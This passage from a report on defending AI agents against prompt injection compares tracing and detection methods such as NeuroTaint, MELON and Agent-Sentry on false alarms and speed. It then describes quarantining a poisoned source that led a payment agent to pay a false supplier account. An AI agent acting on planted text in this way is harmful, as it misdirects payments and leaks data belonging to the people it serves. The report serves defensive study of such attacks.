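| No influence, but a similar topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No influence, and the model could know the answer already | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 cases of implicit influence but wrongly flagged all 14 harmless cases in which the untrusted text and the action were about the same topic. Its overall false-alarm rate was only 8% (16 of 200) because the benchmark contained few such cases, but a payment agent would encounter them constantly. If the agent took the account number from the register after reading a genuine email about the same supplier, NeuroTaint might well wrongly identify the email as the source.

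The comparison may also understate how well FIDES works. FIDES raised no alerts in four of the 20 agent frameworks, and these account for 40 of its 92 misses. The cause could be how the researchers connected FIDES to those frameworks.

A second model can remove many of the false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint flagged and decided which actions were unsafe. It dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also eight of the 187 correct findings.

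### Speed, access and false alarms

| Method | What it needs | Added time | False alarms | Can it run before the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | The agent's prompts and tool calls | One more model call per step | Likely when the user wants the agent to follow a file's instructions | Yes |
| AttnTrace | Attention weights, or an open stand-in model | About 10 seconds per case | About 5% of the texts it named | Designed for use afterwards |
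| Agent-Sentry | Tool calls, sources reported by the agent, and earlier runs | Under 10 milliseconds per run, plus 1.2 seconds per call to the judge | 3.6% to 35.6% of harmless runs | Yes |
| ProvenanceGuard | The request, tool descriptions, history and the agent's plan | 2.9 to 7.5 seconds per case on two smaller models | 14.5% of correct runs in one test | Yes |
| NeuroTaint | The full log, including the agent's reasoning | 0.25 seconds per step on average | 8% of harmless scenarios | No |

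The false-alarm rates come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. In their survey of agent tracing, Wang and colleagues list the papers on Agent-Sentry and NeuroTaint as not yet peer reviewed.

A delay of a few minutes rarely matters for a supplier payment, so a company could run a quick check on every payment and hold suspicious ones while it reruns the agent several times. An agent answering customers in a live chat has less time, so the slower methods are more useful there for investigating incidents afterwards.

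### Cleaning up after a correct finding

Once an investigator has established that C led to D and D led to the payment, the company can quarantine C. The search program stops retrieving it, but the investigator keeps a copy as evidence. If only one sentence in a long policy document is false, the company can remove that sentence and keep the rest. If the whole source is suspect, the company can revoke everything from it.

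Quarantining C does not remove the account number from D. The investigator has to follow the graph forward from C to every note the agent wrote after reading it, then to any notes based on those. Some of these notes may be harmless. Wang and colleagues' survey uses "candidate" for links where a source may have contributed content to a claim but nobody has established that it supports the claim. A person should recheck notes with such links, in D's case by telephoning the supplier, rather than have them deleted automatically.

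The graph also shows which actions to undo. The company can restore an altered register entry from an earlier version and check its hash. It can ask the bank to recall the payment, though the money may already be gone. If the agent emailed the false account number to colleagues, the company can only send a correction. If the agent leaked a password, someone has to change it. Wang and colleagues list recovery among the open problems in the field.

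Finally, the company can repeat the October request several times with the payment tool disconnected. If the agent still proposes the account ending 52, another copy of the number remains in its documents or memory.
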